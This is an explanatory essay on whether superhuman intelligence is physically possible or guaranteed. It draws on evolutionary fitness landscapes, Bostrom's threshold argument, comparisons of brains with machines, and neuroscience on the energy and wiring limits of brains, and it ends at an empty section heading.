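# Is a path to superhuman intelligence guaranteed? Evolution, physics and the place of the human mind

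## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A system has superhuman intelligence if it clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether superhuman intelligence is possible, and about whether it must eventually arise.

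Two claims bear on that disagreement. The first is that nothing in physics or biology requires a path to superhuman intelligence, even if nothing forbids one. The second is that, because evolution has no purpose, it is unlikely to have put humans at the highest peak of intelligence that nature allows, or even on the slope that leads up to it.

People who debate these claims often treat three questions as one. Could some arrangement of matter think better than any person does? Can anyone reach such a design with the tools, materials and knowledge they have? And would improving minds of the human kind, step by step, lead there? A safe roughly illustrates the difference. Some combination opens it, but whether a burglar finds that combination before morning depends on how many there are to try. Whether the burglar can start from a nearly right number and improve it depends on the lock, since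 a good lock gives no sign that two digits out of three are correct.

### Permitted and required

The laws of nature permit a thing if none of them rules it out. They require it if they ensure that it exists or that something will reach it. For example, physics permits a bridge across a strait if steel can carry the load over that span, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will design or build one. The strait may never have a bridge because nobody pays for it, or because the only firm that could have designed it goes bankrupt.

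One well-known statement about superhuman intelligence holds that physics permits it. A group of experts that included the physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted in a PsyPost explainer, wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" so as to compute better than human brains do. But according to Matthew Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is the mathematical model of step-by-step calculation that Alan Turing proposed in 1936.) Fox treats these two limits as equivalent. If quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe, a quantum computer can simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. Nobody can prove this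 thesis, but Fox thinks contemporary physics supports it.

Brains are physical systems, so both prohibitions apply to people as much as to machines. The prohibitions limit what any possible mind can do, but they don't establish how far below that limit humans are.

A statement of requirement is much stronger. Kelly (2017), writing in *Wired*, reported that nine prominent experts on a conference panel had all agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". Kelly thinks they were wrong. Either way, "inevitable" depends on premises that don't come from physics: that people will keep trying, that money and know-how will hold out, and that no gap in the route is too wide for them to cross. Someone may have good grounds for believing all of this, but they will be economic and technical.

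Biologists, too, once believed in a required path. *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) recounts that at the turn of the twentieth century many palaeontologists thought internal forces drove evolution and natural selection played a smaller part. The idea that evolution inevitably makes some sort of progress has persisted, although natural selection contains no drive towards it.

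### A climb without foresight

Individuals differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. When carriers of one variant leave more offspring than the rest, that variant becomes more common. The whole process is this step repeated, and each round depends only on which individuals reproduce under current conditions. If a mutation would be useful only together with three others that no individual yet carries, its possible future value does not help it spread. Deane (2013), in *Human enhancement*, borrows a phrase from the biologist François Jacob to describe this, calling evolution a "tinkerer, not an engineer".

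A useful mutation first has to occur, and even then it spreads slowly. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent. It takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, or about 230,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation.

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew a picture of this process that biologists still use, after his mentor worried that an audience of biologists would not follow the mathematics. Wright began by counting gene combinations. In pure-bred individuals, five genes with two versions each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each one change away from five others and two changes away from ten. A thousand genes give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a 302-digit number far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe. Any actual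 species contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

A fitness landscape gives each combination a height, equal to the reproductive success of its carriers, and places combinations one small change apart side by side. A local peak is a design that every small change makes worse, though a distant design may be better. The slope of a peak, which mathematicians would call its basin, is the set of designs from which small improvements lead up to it. Valleys are the worse designs between two peaks, which a lineage has to cross or jump to get from one to the other. Wright thought that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", and that countless higher ones might lie beyond the valleys. The highest available peak is the best design that the laws of nature and the available materials allow.

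NCSE, an American organisation that supports the teaching of evolution, gives the example of an imaginary bird population whose landscape has two peaks, a lower one for short deep beaks and a higher one for long shallow beaks. If the birds have short deep beaks, slightly longer and shallower ones make them worse at feeding. Selection therefore keeps the population on the lower peak, although anyone who could see the whole landscape could identify a better beak shape.

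The human appendix may be a real case. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection could kill. But a smaller appendix raises the risk of infection, so losing the organ gradually would reduce fitness at first. Bostrom and colleagues offer this account with some caution. If it is right, selection could remove the appendix only in a single step.

Wright thought the central problem of evolution was how lineages cross valleys. He proposed that a species splits into small groups, chance carries some of them off their peak, and a group that lands on a better slope then spreads. More than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how often this happens. Pigliucci doubts that the problem is well posed. Wright's picture has two dimensions, but a realistic one would need thousands, and later mathematical models suggest that with so many dimensions there may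 be ways around the valleys. Pigliucci also mentions a more modest view of selection, in which it only removes what is not good enough, so a species need not even be at the top of its own hill.

### Fitness is a different height from intelligence

Natural selection favors designs only for their reproductive success. If we score the same designs by cognitive ability instead, we get an intelligence landscape, whose peaks may be in different places. For example, a mutation that makes people reason better but need more food leads uphill in intelligence but, wherever food is short, downhill in fitness. Biologists call this a trade-off, meaning that improving one trait makes another worse. Bostrom and colleagues note that bats that hunt in open surroundings have relatively small brains, as one would expect where food is hard to get and hunting takes little thought.

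So a species can be at a fitness peak even though small changes could still make it cleverer, because each of those changes would leave it with fewer offspring. Selection has then reached a constrained optimum, the best design given fixed limits such as the number of neurons, the food supply and the size of the birth canal. If one of these limits loosens, for example through farming or caesarean sections, the best design may change.

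The two landscapes are still related. Good judgement keeps people alive, and Bostrom and colleagues allow that general cognitive ability was probably somewhat useful to hunter-gatherers. By contrast, they say, there has been little specific selection for formal mathematics and literacy, and they would not be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved both skills. How closely fitness and intelligence were linked in the human lineage is an empirical question that cannot be settled just by noting that selection is blind.

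### Faster, collective and better minds

Much of the vocabulary for minds above the human level comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines a "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields range from dealing with other people and judging wisely to doing original science. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are far worse than a person at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, can't hold a conversation.

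In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

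These forms depend on the landscape to very different degrees. A mind that ran the human way of thinking a thousand times faster, on quicker parts, could be superhuman by a wide margin without anyone having found a better way to think. A collective could improve by adding members or by organising them better. A quality superintelligence requires some person or process to find a better way of thinking than the human one, so the worry about peaks and valleys applies most strongly to this form. Bostrom expects that each form could eventually produce the others, which would make a route to speed a route to quality as well, but that is a conjecture about what fast minds would invent. *Superintelligence 5* points out that nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten, and some critics doubt that intelligence has a single scale.

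### What follows from a process without purpose

An author who cites the blindness of evolution to show how much room there is above humans must accept that the same blindness counts against reaching the highest peak by improving on humans. If humans are not at the highest available peak, something higher exists. But if they are not on the slope of that peak either, small improvements to human-like minds lead up another hill and may end at a lower summit, though one still above the present human position, perhaps well above it.

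Evolution's lack of purpose does not by itself make it unlikely that a lineage is on the right slope. On a landscape with a single peak, blind climbing ends at the top. If there are a thousand peaks with slopes of equal size, a lineage that starts at a random point has one chance in a thousand of being on the slope of the highest. If the highest peak's slope covers nine-tenths of the landscape, the chance is nine in ten. The argument therefore needs a premise about the shape of the intelligence landscape, which nobody has mapped, and another about how far the climb in fitness was also a climb in intelligence.

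A valley that blocks natural selection may not block a person with a plan. A genetic engineer can start from a goal, work backwards and make all the necessary changes at once, as Bostrom and colleagues point out. Engineers can also use materials that no organism could, such as silicon chips. But much of the recent progress in artificial intelligence has come without such a plan. Developers rely on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a program in many small steps, each chosen to reduce its errors. They do not need to understand intelligence for this to work, just as natural selection produced human beings without understanding it, according to *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Blind methods can therefore make progress, but a search by small steps can also stop at a local peak, even when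 people have chosen the starting point and the target.

There are four competing views. Bostrom and others hold that humans are far below what is possible, and that machines in particular could go much higher. A second view is that human cognition is close to a limit. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* attributes this to physical constraints on brains, while Philosophy Now's *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes the extreme position that no higher intelligence will ever evolve. A third, more agnostic view is that designs for higher intelligence may well exist, but nothing guarantees that evolution or engineers will reach them. Finally, Kelly and others deny that there is any single scale on which one mind could rank above another.

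## The view that humans are far below what is possible

People who think humans are far below what is possible often start from how young civilisation is. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom says we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", rather than the smartest possible biological species, and that we fill this niche because we got there first. On this view, a much less clever species would never have started a civilisation.

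### The threshold argument

There is an argument behind Bostrom's remark, and the fullest version of it is in Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?*, a blog post. It goes roughly like this:

1. A species needs some minimum level of intelligence to start a technological civilisation.
2. Our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually, over millions of years, until they reached that minimum.
3. Civilisation began soon after they reached it.
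4. Civilisations develop much faster than species evolve, so selection has had no time to raise human intelligence much further.
5. Humans today are therefore close to the minimum for civilisation.
6. The minimum for civilisation is unlikely to be the maximum that the laws of physics allow, so humans are probably well below the maximum.

Technically Exists estimates that brains like a rat's took about 50 million years to evolve into brains like a chimpanzee's, and only about 5 million more to become human. It dates the start of farming to about 12,000 years ago, so civilisation covers about a quarter of one per cent of those last 5 million years.

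Twelve thousand years is long enough for a few strongly favoured mutations to spread, but not for a long series of weakly favoured ones in which each can spread only after the one before. At 25 years a generation, it is 480 generations. In that time a mutation with the 0.1 per cent advantage of the earlier example would have spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to only about 0.016 per cent. A mutation with a 2 per cent advantage could have reached half the population.

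The claim that civilisation began "soon" is weaker. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) puts the age of the higher cognitive abilities, such as conceptual thinking and calculation, at probably less than 100,000 years. If the true figure is close to 100,000, people had these abilities for almost 90,000 years, or about 3,500 generations, before anyone farmed. Perhaps an unsuitable climate, too few neighbours or too little accumulated knowledge held them back, rather than a lack of intelligence. If so, humans may be further above the minimum needed for civilisation than Bostrom's "stupidest possible" suggests.

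The same date also gives the view some support. Korteling and colleagues point out that the abilities needed for basic survival, including perception and movement, have been evolving for more than a billion years, which is why tying a shoelace feels easy although it involves millions of nerve signals. Abstract reasoning developed from these older abilities only recently. They call it "embryonal" on the evolutionary time scale, and they think its newness helps to explain why people can hold so little in mind at once and why psychologists have described more than 200 systematic biases in human judgement. If selection has only begun to act on abstract reasoning, there is probably still room for it to improve.

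Even if the first five steps are right and people are barely clever enough for civilisation, we still don't know how far they are below the best possible mind. That mind might be slightly better than a human one or a million times better. In either case, a civilisation starts when some species crosses the threshold, so its members are just above the minimum when they first wonder how much better a mind could be. Since we would expect to be near the minimum either way, being there is no evidence for one possibility over the other.

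The first five steps remove one reason for thinking that humans are near the top, namely that the climb stopped at the human level because there was nowhere left to go. The dates suggest instead that civilisation arrived before the climb had finished. The conclusion that humans are far below the maximum also requires the sixth step, which needs support of its own.

### Constraints that bind brains and not machines

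In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes human cognitive abilities as "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He argues that all human thinking, even in groups and with the help of technology, depends on the brain, which has particular constraints that other possible minds would not share. Luke Muehlhauser makes the same case in his essay *Plenty of Room Above Us*. He calls the human level of intelligence "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker", which evolution left where it did because of constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal.

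Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI systems, has published a list of its own. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Put together with the points that Carlsmith and Muehlhauser make, the comparison looks like this:

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Has to fit in a skull, which has to fit through the birth canal | Can fill a warehouse |
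| Energy | Runs on about 20 watts, which a person has to eat | Draws on the electricity grid |
| Signals | Travel at some hundreds of metres a second at most | Travel up to about a million times faster |
| Steps in sequence | Can't do more than about a hundred in quick succession | Can run long chains of steps quickly |
| Wear | Tires within hours, declines over decades | Can move to new hardware |
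| Copying | Every child has to learn from the beginning | A copy keeps everything the original learned |
| Editing | People can barely inspect or change how they think | Engineers can change the program |
| Sharing experience | Goes through speech and writing | Identical copies can pass on what they learn directly |

Most of these rows concern speed, size and number. They would let a machine do more thinking, or do it sooner, without giving it a better way to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), rely heavily on such advantages. In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* roughly estimates that human-style thought could run 10,000 times faster on hardware that existed in 2025, even if a chip needed a thousand operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. At that rate, a year of thinking would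 take about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares say the calculation does not predict what a full simulation of a neuron would need. They say it also leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that changed the picture much.

Removing a constraint helps only if it was the one holding the mind back. A scientist who thinks 10,000 times faster still waits six months for the result of a six-month drug trial. Some constraints may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, that people form deep models of the world because they take in and give out information slowly, which forces them to compress what they know into a few good concepts. A machine that can take in far more information is under less pressure to compress it, so it might never learn to, or might arrive at concepts very unlike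 ours. Training on human writing seems to pass on some human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough. They also acknowledge that analogue hardware, which is more like a brain, could in principle use less energy than digital hardware.

Still, they think it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Their confidence depends partly on running many copies together, because a large, well-organised group of copies could outperform any person even if no single copy were much cleverer than the best humans. They expect the level that machines reach to depend on limits to computing power, or on diminishing returns from adding more of it, neither of which has any obvious connection with the size of a human skull.

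### What physics permits

Hawking's well-known statement about physics comes from *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The sentence first claims that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", then that no physical law rules out a better arrangement of particles than a brain. People often quote the second claim without the words around it.

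The second claim is much weaker than the first and does not support it. Physics does set fundamental limits. Even Genewein and colleagues, who are not pessimistic about machines, list several and insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The second claim requires only that those limits lie above the brain, which is plausible given how many of the brain's constraints come from anatomy and diet. Korteling and colleagues also make this claim, and conclude that there is no insurmountable physical reason why machines could not one day become much more intelligent than people.

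Every version of this view is a claim about what is possible. Hawking and his co-authors said only that an explosive transition to superhuman machines "is possible", and Yudkowsky and Soares write of what the laws of physics "permit". Bostrom goes further in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014), where he calls biological brains "unlikely to be the final stage of intelligence", but only on the conditions that science and technology keep advancing and that no catastrophe destroys us first. Those conditions are about history, so a reader could accept everything Hawking and his colleagues say about particles and still reject both.

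### Would a nearby ceiling be a coincidence?

The sixth step of the threshold argument relies on the idea that a ceiling just above the human level would be a strange coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in another page of their supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. They accept that intelligence is complicated and that machines may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that machines will "conveniently hit a wall close to the human capability range". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, asserts without these qualifications that "there isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities".

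How strong is this? Pretend for a moment that we can measure intelligence in multiples of the human level, and that the ceiling lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000. Suppose also that it is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude, so that the range from 1 to 10 gets the same chance as the range from 10 to 100, and so on. There are six such ranges. The stretch from 1 to 2 takes up log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of the lowest one. The chance that the ceiling is within a factor of two of the human level is then

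0.30 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. On these assumptions a nearby ceiling really would be a coincidence.

Now take someone who has a reason to expect a nearby ceiling. Perhaps they think that whatever stops brains from improving would stop any thinking thing. They put half their prior weight (their degree of belief before looking at further evidence) on a ceiling within a factor of two, and spread the other half as before. Their answer is

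0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.53,

or about 53 per cent. Changing the width of the range makes much less difference than this. If the ceiling could be at most a thousand times the human level, the two answers are about 10 and 55 per cent. If it could be as high as a trillion times, they are about 2.5 and 51 per cent.

The calculation shows only how far the answer depends on the prior, and none of these figures is an estimate. Intelligence has no agreed ratio scale, meaning no agreed zero and unit that would make "twice as intelligent" meaningful in the way "twice as heavy" is. An IQ of 140 is not double an IQ of 70, because the test only places people relative to one another. The choice of scale also changes the question. Suppose one scale scores minds in some way and a second uses the squares of those scores. Both rank all minds in the same order, but a mind that scores twice as high as a human on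 the first scores four times as high on the second, so "within a factor of two" sets a different ceiling on each scale.

The disagreement is over whether the threshold for civilisation and the ceiling on intelligence have separate causes. It would be a coincidence for the two to fall at the same level only if they do. If a power cut stops a lift at the ninth floor, it would be odd for the building to have exactly nine floors, but if the lift stops there because it has reached the top of the shaft, nine floors is what one would expect. The dates in the threshold argument make it believable that civilisation interrupted the growth of human intelligence, but they don't rule out that this growth was already levelling off when civilisation began.

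Muehlhauser gives a different reason to doubt that the ceiling on intelligence is nearby. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, he observes that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot seems vast to us but is tiny next to the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. If the whole human range is a thin band on a long scale, it would be a coincidence for the ceiling to fall within it or just above it. But like the calculation, this comparison only shows how much of the scale lies below humans, and we have to assume how much lies above.

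### Is there anything to climb?

The main objection to the threshold argument is that a lack of time for human intelligence to evolve further does not show that much higher intelligence is possible. Humans could be far below the limit or just below it, and the lack of time is compatible with either. Defenders of the argument have several replies, some better than others.

Carlsmith thinks the variation in cognitive ability among people and between species suggests that minds could be much better than ours. Differences between people do show that a typical human brain is not the best that human biology can produce. But superhuman intelligence means exceeding the best people, and these differences don't show that anything can. Similarly, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky and Soares stress, shows that intelligence can rise above the chimpanzee level, but not whether it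 can rise above ours.

Carlsmith and Muehlhauser also cite machines that already beat people at particular tasks, such as arithmetic. Human performance clearly isn't the limit on those tasks. Muehlhauser says there is "no reason in principle" why machines could not surpass us at general reasoning by a similar margin. That may be true, but knowing of no obstacle is weaker support than having evidence of a way to build such machines.

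Genewein and colleagues offer a more theoretical reply, using the Legg-Hutter score. It defines intelligence as average performance across all tasks a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. AIXI gives the upper limit of intelligence an exact meaning, but no computer can run it, and any physical mind, human or artificial, must fall short of it. This doesn't show how much of the distance between a human and AIXI a buildable machine could cover. Genewein and colleagues use the score mainly to make sense of the idea that intelligence comes in degrees, and don't apply it literally.

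The reply from speed is the hardest to rebut, because a speed or collective superintelligence would be possible even if the human way of thinking is the best there is. It would only need faster or more numerous minds. But somebody would first have to get human-quality thinking into a machine. The laws of physics permit that too, but they don't provide a method. Going on to build minds that think better, and not just faster, would take what the philosopher David Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce still more intelligent systems.

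A critic can still question whether raw thinking power put humans ahead. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, notes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and their relatives, and the other primates are on very different branches of the tree of life, yet all seem to have reached similar limits. Humans went far beyond those limits despite being genetically very close to other primates. The essay argues that what we call intelligence is fundamentally limited by data. Its explanation, drawn from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, is that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what earlier generations had learned. If so, the threshold for civilisation was largely a threshold for accumulating knowledge, and a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster about the same facts may soon run out of new conclusions to draw.

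The defenders can answer this from the last rows of the table. If shared knowledge matters most, minds that copy their memories perfectly and pool their experience directly ought to benefit more than any species that has to teach its young by talking to them. But these minds would also need new experience. Genewein and colleagues say a shortage of good training data could slow machines down, and suggest that machines may get round it by learning from their own activity, in simulations and in the real world. It is still unclear whether they can do so in every field, and the answer has little to do with how much time evolution had.

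## The view that human cognition is close to a limit

People who think human cognition is close to a limit doubt that evolution had many worthwhile improvements left to make, as it should have had if human intelligence stopped rising only because civilisation arrived first. They argue that nearly every change that would make a brain more capable would also make it slower, less reliable or more demanding of energy, and that humans are near the point where the drawbacks outweigh the gains. The science writer Douglas Fox surveyed the physical evidence for this, which comes from neuroscience, in Scientific American in 2011.

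### What a better brain would cost

A neuron sends electrical pulses down a long fibre called an axon, which branches and connects to other neurons. A brain could therefore improve by having more neurons, faster axons, more connections, or smaller parts packed closer together.

More neurons need more food. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy. In newborns, the share is 65 per cent, according to Scientific American. An adult brain running on 20 watts uses about 410 kilocalories a day. A brain twice the size would need another 410, or four or five slices of bread, if each gram used as much energy. That is easy to get from a supermarket, but a forager would have to find it every day, even in the worst month of a drought.

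Humans have unusually large brains for their body size. Among mammals, brain mass rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass. A muskrat has 16 times the body mass of a mouse, so the rule predicts that its brain is 16^¾ = 8 times as large. A human brain is 7.5 times as large as the rule predicts, compared with 5.3 times for a bottlenose dolphin and half the predicted size for an ox. But size alone doesn't make an animal clever. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, and cows aren't noticeably smarter than mice.

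One reason is that bigger brains are harder to wire. Mammal species with bigger brains usually have bigger neurons, which can connect to more other neurons. But bigger neurons sit further apart, so the axons between them are longer and signals take longer to arrive. An elephant's brain is about five million times the size of a honeybee's, and a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross it.

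Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy. According to Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises its signal speed by only about 40 per cent. Doubling the speed therefore takes two doublings of width (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2) and four times the energy. If a brain became twice as long, wide and tall, its longest axons would have to be twice as long and four times as wide to deliver signals in the same time as before. Each of these axons would grow in volume by a factor of 2 × 4² = 32, while the brain's volume would grow by a factor of only 2³ = 8, so the same number of long axons would take up four times as large a share of the brain.

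Myelin, a fatty insulation around many long axons, speeds up signals and helps real brains avoid some of this problem, but not all of it. In species with larger brains, white matter, which consists of axons, grows faster than grey matter, which contains the main bodies of the neurons. If the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain thickened enough to keep up with a growing brain, it would push the halves so far apart that the extra distance would cancel the gain.

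Neurons are harder to keep connected in a larger brain. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, and they can't grow enough to stay equally well connected. Larger brains instead have more specialised areas, with dense connections inside each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this specialisation is mostly a way of coping with size, though researchers long treated it as a sign of intelligence.

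How directly brain areas are connected seems to matter for intelligence. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found from brain scans that people with fewer intermediate areas between one part of the brain and another tended to have higher IQs. The same year, Edward Bullmore's group reported that among 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas were best at holding several numbers in mind. These are only correlations, and 29 people is a small sample. But if they hold up, some people's brains are already better connected than others'.

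Packing neurons more closely would shorten the delays, but it requires smaller parts. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Random heat motion can flip a valve open or shut. A stiffer valve would flip randomly less often but take more energy to open. Neurons have valves that open easily, and so many of them that a few random flips don't matter. A thinner axon has room for fewer valves, so each random flip matters more.

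Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated in papers of 2005 and 2007 that valves opening by accident start to matter when an axon is only about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a five-thousandth of a millimetre or less. At that width, a single accidental opening can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six accidental pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

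Laughlin concludes that the axons in the brain's grey matter are close to the physical limit on their thickness. This is the most precise result in the survey, but it rules out only one way of improving a brain and leaves open whether the same axons could be arranged better. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns from further investment instead.

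Trends across species also need some care, because primates don't follow the one seen in rodents. In 2007 Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most neurons in the primate cortex, the brain's outer layer, hardly grow as brains get bigger. Brain mass doubles from the marmoset to the owl monkey, and the number of neurons roughly doubles too. When a rodent brain doubles in mass, it gains only about 60 per cent more neurons. After ten doublings, a rodent brain would have about 110 times as many neurons, and a primate brain 1,024 times as many. Humans have roughly 100 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain, while a rodent with that many would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might well have wrongly concluded that no animal could carry a human number of neurons.

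Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, has another reason to think that brains have little left to gain. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals look very different, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages evolve the same solution, it is often about as good as the available parts allow. But all of these lineages inherited neurons that had evolved more than half a billion years ago, so the similarity of their circuits doesn't rule out a better design that requires a different kind of part.

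### When more of a trait stops helping

Energy and wiring create trade-offs, and some psychologists argue that attention and memory have their own. They argue that these trade-offs explain why people don't already have the abilities that stimulants and memory drugs are meant to provide. If a simple molecular change could improve memory without any drawback, natural selection should have spread it long ago.

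Some of these trade-offs occur within a single task. Suppose a berry picker gets 45 per cent of a bush's berries in the first minute, 45 per cent of what is left in the second, and so on, and needs five minutes to walk to the next bush. Staying one minute at each bush yields about 4.5 bushes' worth of berries an hour, staying three minutes yields about 6.3, and staying ten yields only 4.0. The best moment to leave is when the rate of picking has fallen to the average rate for the whole trip, including walking. Many mental tasks also require a person to decide when to drop one approach and try another. A drug that makes people more persistent would help a picker who leaves after one minute but hurt one who already leaves after three.

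Experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File reported in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In 2009 Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamine before a word-association task, and found that low scorers improved while high scorers got worse. People who already do well on a test have less room to improve, which might explain the modafinil result. It wouldn't explain why high scorers got worse on amphetamine, but Farah's group called its study preliminary.

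Other trade-offs occur between tasks. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble remembering faces because each change of expression confused him. People with a high working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, do better on many tests but are more likely to miss their own name when someone says it in a conversation they are not following. But Shereshevsky was one man, and missing one's name is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of a better memory. These cases show that improvements can have side effects, but not that every improvement must have a serious one.

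The theory behind the examples is more persuasive. Suppose two abilities share a budget of 50 units, and each scores the square root of the units it receives. An even split gives 5 + 5 = 10. Moving 24 units from the second ability to the first gives 7 + 1 = 8. Whenever returns diminish and selection has already reached the best split, a large boost to one ability lowers the other by more than the first gains. But this holds only while the budget stays fixed. With 98 units, both abilities could score 7. A well-fed person has a larger budget than a hungry one, and a machine can have a far larger budget than either.

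Griffin, Gosrani and Eccles (2026), in *Beyond Comorbidity*, reject the idea that selection has produced a single best kind of mind. They argue that a trait that helps in one environment can be harmful in another, and that the common, highly heritable forms of autism and ADHD have persisted because they were useful in particular settings. Part of their evidence is that these traits are too common for selection to have been steadily removing them (estimates for ADHD are about 5 to 8 per cent of people). This is not conclusive, because new mutations can keep a harmful trait fairly common when many genes each contribute a little to it. But if Griffin and colleagues are right, human minds represent several different compromises, and calling the human mind nearly optimal makes little sense without naming an environment.

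### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In 2009 Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this kind of reasoning into a test for proposed improvements to human beings, called the evolutionary optimality challenge, which Bostrom and colleagues updated in 2021. The challenge is to answer a question: if a change would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" When nobody has a good answer, we can reasonably suspect that the change has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of good answer, each of which applies to cases where people might do better than evolution did.

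One answer is that the trade-off has changed. Human brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.4, according to Bostrom and colleagues, so differences in size statistically account for about 16 per cent of the variance in ability (0.4² = 0.16). Slightly more brain growth in the womb or in infancy would have been a burden for hunter-gatherers, but it might be worthwhile now that food and childbirth constrain people less. The demands on people have changed too. Noticing movement at the edge of one's vision used to help people avoid predators, but it is less useful to someone who has to read a spreadsheet for three hours. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and without fully understanding its other functions, nobody can tell whether the trade-off has changed.

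A different answer is evolutionary incapacity, meaning that selection could not have produced the trait, such as silicon chips, even if it would have been useful. Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that selection must also have been unable to get the same effect by other means. If our ancestors would have benefited from more computing power, extra neurons could have supplied it, so we still have to explain why they didn't evolve more neurons. Much of the explanation is probably that extra neurons need more energy and wiring.

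Evolution can also get stuck at a local peak, short of the best arrangement. One version of the APOE gene, called ε4, lowers the incidence of diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain, but it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. It would be better to keep the early benefits and silence the gene later. Other genes may eventually evolve that counteract the harm, but this can take a long time.

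The last answer is value discordance, which means that people want something that selection doesn't favour. Suppose a pill improves long-term memory, and neither altered trade-offs nor incapacity explains why we don't already remember that well. Bostrom and colleagues say we should then expect the pill to reduce fitness somehow, and try to work out how. Mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. If the pill led people to have fewer children, many would take it anyway, but they would probably be less willing if it caused chronic pain.

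So the challenge is a good reason to distrust simple biological improvements that seem to have no downside, but it is not evidence that human intelligence is nearly as high as it can go. Bostrom and colleagues deny that their argument assumes evolution is optimal, and all three answers describe ways a brain can be well adapted and still leave room for a more intelligent one.

### Does pregnancy set a boundary?

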